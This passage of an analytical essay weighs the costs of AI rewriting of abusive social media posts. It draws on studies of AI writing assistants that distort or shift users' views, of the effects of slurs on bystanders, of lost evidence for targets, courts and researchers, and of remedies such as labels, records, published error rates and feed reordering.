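Writers noticed some of these changes. Heavy users of AI in Abdulhai and colleagues' study said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written without help. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme, rating its acceptability at 35 out of 100 on average. But warning a new group that this tends to happen had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. Perhaps they thought the gain in clarity was worth it. Some may also have assumed the warning didn't apply to their text, since it didn't show them which sentences had changed.

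The distortions affected readers too. In a game played for real money, people could send up to 20 pence to the writer of a paragraph, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. They sent 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions further, by 1.41 points out of 100. Both effects were larger where the AI had changed the impression of the writer most, and there was no clear gain in persuasion where it had changed little.

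Suggestions can also influence the person writing. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about subjects such as the death penalty with an autocomplete tool they had deliberately biased. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, people's opinions moved in the direction of the tool's bias. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the information scientist Mor Naaman says few people realise that chatbots are pushing them to think a certain way. By contrast, when Argyle and colleagues offered politer phrasings to people arguing about guns, their views on the issue didn't change, perhaps because the suggestions didn't favour either side.

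Similar changes seem to be happening outside the laboratory. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied millions of comments posted on Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberals' and conservatives' comments both became more partisan, by enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their side, but they also became less toxic. Nobody can be sure which comments involved AI, and the study measured political slant by counting phrases that each party uses in Congress, so comments that just sound more like speeches might count as more partisan. Still, the findings are a good reason not to assume that people who argue more politely have come to agree.

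These findings apply only partly to detoxification. A detoxifier is meant to reduce visible anger, not to make a writer sound more certain or more hopeful. But the same kinds of model do both kinds of rewriting, and the two are hard to separate. In the prompt that Ziegenbein and colleagues use for editing inappropriate arguments, someone begins a post about abortion, "for everyone who is talking about RAPE, let me ask you one thing!!!!" The example answer is "For those discussing rape, consider this:". The capitals and exclamation marks are removed on the grounds of "Toxic Emotions". If a platform did this to every angry post about abortion, a visitor might conclude that people discuss it calmly.

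### What readers are spared

The case for rewriting starts with the harm abuse does to people who see it. In *Not “just words”*, Fasoli, Paladino and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment that comes close to testing the swap of a slur for a neutral word. They gave 93 heterosexual Italian students a word-association task containing a slur for gay men, a neutral word for them, or a general insult that people find equally offensive. The students then chose words to associate with gay and heterosexual people, some related to humans, such as "citizen", and others to animals, such as "paw".

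Those who had seen the slur associated fewer of the human words with gay people than those who had seen either the neutral word or the insult. A second study, in Australia, flashed the words too briefly for participants to notice and found the same effect. People exposed to the slur also kept more physical distance from a gay man. In a related experiment, heterosexual participants divided an imaginary budget between preventing sterility and preventing HIV. They favoured their own group more after reading a slur than after reading a neutral word.

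These experiments suggest that replacing a slur can protect gay men from its effects on bystanders, even if the men never read it. The general insult didn't have the same effect, so the experiments don't support removing ordinary swearing. The studies measured reactions to a single word soon after people saw it, so they can't show how long the effect lasts or whether a slur within an argument has the same effect.

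*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies of how exposure to hate affects people. It reports most effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. In experiments, exposure worsened attitudes towards the attacked groups by 0.41, though the margin of error ranges from almost nothing to 0.82. Exposure also lowered trust between groups by 0.31 and increased hateful comments from others by 0.51. The largest effect, 1.1, was on symptoms of depression, but only two results support it. Exposure did not increase support for political violence, and the review found no clear direct effect on hate crimes.

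This review counts contempt for a group as hate speech whatever words express it, so changing the vocabulary may not prevent all of these effects. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* gives the example of a tweet whose author wanted to put "all Obamas people" on an island, and listed gay people, Black people, Mexicans and "uneducated birth control women". The rewrite replaces the tweet's term for gay people with "LGBTQ+ individuals" and drops "uneducated", but keeps the wish to put all of these people on an island.

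The other argument for rewriting is that it preserves more speech than deletion does. A tweet about police violence may contain an insult and an account of what an officer did, and a rewrite may keep the account. This is a good argument against deleting the tweet, but not against leaving it alone, especially if its only offence is a swear word.

### What people no longer find out

When a program removes slurs from many people's posts, the people targeted lose a warning that hostility is growing. If Draco's whole house at school begins writing about mudbloods, and a program changes the word to "muggle-borns" every time, Hermione won't know that the house has turned against her. Blocking Draco wouldn't help, because the danger doesn't come from him alone. A mosque or a gay club deciding whether to hire a guard faces the same problem, and would learn more from the number of hostile posts than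 from reading any one of them.

Police and courts lose evidence if the platform keeps only the rewritten version of a post. Suppose a man writes that he will burn down the town hall on Friday, and a program turns this into a remark about how much the council annoys him. Nobody who reads the remark will report it, and if he does set the fire, the prosecutor will have no record of the threat.

Researchers who study online toxicity would lose much of the speech they study. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 223 papers that used Perspective as a tool or a point of comparison, including 50 that measured toxicity in online discussion. On a platform that rewrote all abuse, such a study would mostly measure how well the rewriting program worked. If hostile posts seemed to increase in March, the cause might be an election or a new version of the program. Habibi and colleagues needed toxic tweets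 for their study, so they couldn't have carried it out on such a platform.

If the program also smooths the rest of the message, it removes more than abuse. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when language models revised personal stories, they moved from telling events as they happened to looking back on them from a distance, and used fewer words such as "because". This happened whether the models were told to "rewrite" or to "improve" the stories. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that rewriting preserved the core meaning of texts but made their authors seem older, more male and more liberal. A researcher trying to work out from the rewritten messages who opposes a policy, and what experiences led them to, could be wrong about both.

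A program that rewrites posts also has to apply somebody's standard of politeness. The company running it decides how people should have said something, as well as what they may not say. Every moderated platform imposes somebody's rules, and deletion imposes them more harshly, but it doesn't prescribe the wording. Chronis's worry about making rational debate the standard for good speech becomes much more serious when one model supplies the wording for millions of people.

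One company's measure can spread to many uses, as Perspective did. *Bye Bye Perspective API* covers papers that used it to measure discussion, choose training data for language models, and evaluate what the models wrote. Jigsaw announces on its *Perspective API* page that the service will close after 31 December 2026. Researchers, who had no say in the decision, will then find it hard to compare new posts with old ones on the same scale.

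Casual readers probably gain more than they lose from not seeing slurs, because few of them need the exact word. The people who lose out are mainly those with a particular reason to know what was said, such as targets, investigators and researchers. A platform could show most people the rewritten version and still give these groups what they need, provided it keeps a record of what it removed.

### Labels, originals, records and error rates

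A visible label on each rewritten post would restore some of the information about hostility that rewriting removes. In the example at the start, 25 supporters' posts and 100 opponents' posts would carry labels. Few readers will count them, so the platform should publish the totals. It should also count swearing separately from slurs and threats. Otherwise, a cheerful thread full of expletives would look as dangerous as a campaign against muggle-borns.

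Labels may have less effect on the impression readers form as they scroll. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, warnings didn't change how writers treated AI text, and people who see the same small notice on every eighth post may soon stop noticing it. The experiment tested general warnings on writers, though, so it is only weak evidence of how readers would respond to labels on particular posts.

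Access to the original works well for someone who cares about one message. The target can decide whether to look, and a journalist can check a quotation. It does little to show how angry a debate is overall, since hardly anyone will open 125 originals to find out. Screenshots will also circulate without the link to the original. If everybody can open the original with one click, a group of harassers can still use the platform to show one another what they wrote. A platform could let only the targets and people with a good reason open originals that contain slurs or threats, but it would then have to judge the reasons.

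Keeping records would address most of the objections from courts and researchers. Each record would need the original and rewritten text, the date, the version of the program, and the reason for each change. This is technically easy, since Ziegenbein and colleagues' format already pairs every edit with a reason. But the platform would then hold an archive of the worst things its users have written, with their names attached, which hackers and some governments would want. Researchers who count hostile posts rarely need names, so the platform could give them an anonymous copy and keep the full one for a limited time, requiring a court order to open it.

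Of these remedies, only published error rates would reveal the tilt in the last row of the table, and a single average could hide it. In that row, 50 of the 1,000 posts lost their opinion, so the company could truthfully announce that 95% of posts kept theirs. But the losses included 2% of supporters' posts and 8% of opponents', which raised apparent support for the policy by nearly two points. To show this, the company would have to publish separate rates for each side of an argument, each topic and each dialect. Habibi and colleagues' results suggest starting with the topics of racism and the police.

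Embedding similarity is an inadequate measure of error because a rewrite can score 0.97 and still change what was meant. Comparing readers' impressions of the originals and the rewrites, as proposed earlier, would work better, and Röttger and colleagues' study shows that researchers can do this on a large scale. Someone outside the company should choose the posts, because the company could easily pick a week when most people were arguing about something minor, such as parking.

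A company won't necessarily fix an error once it has been found. Röttger and colleagues tried instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position, but this didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration of people's views. When they instead generated several versions and chose the one that a trained model predicted would distort the position least, the exaggeration fell by 54.6%. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, probably because the more faithful versions also made them sound less clear and confident. A company that competes for users may not accept that drop unless somebody is publishing figures on the distortion.

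A platform can also leave posts unchanged and reorder them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several ways of reordering people's social media feeds. One moved up posts with nuance, compassion and personal stories, and moved down posts with threats and attacks on people's identity. It reduced hostility between political camps by 0.042 standard deviations, a very small effect. Reordering avoids misquotation and leaves the evidence in place, but it can still create the same problem as deletion. If the platform pushed all 125 abusive posts far enough down, support for the policy would again look like 54% to anyone who didn't keep scrolling.
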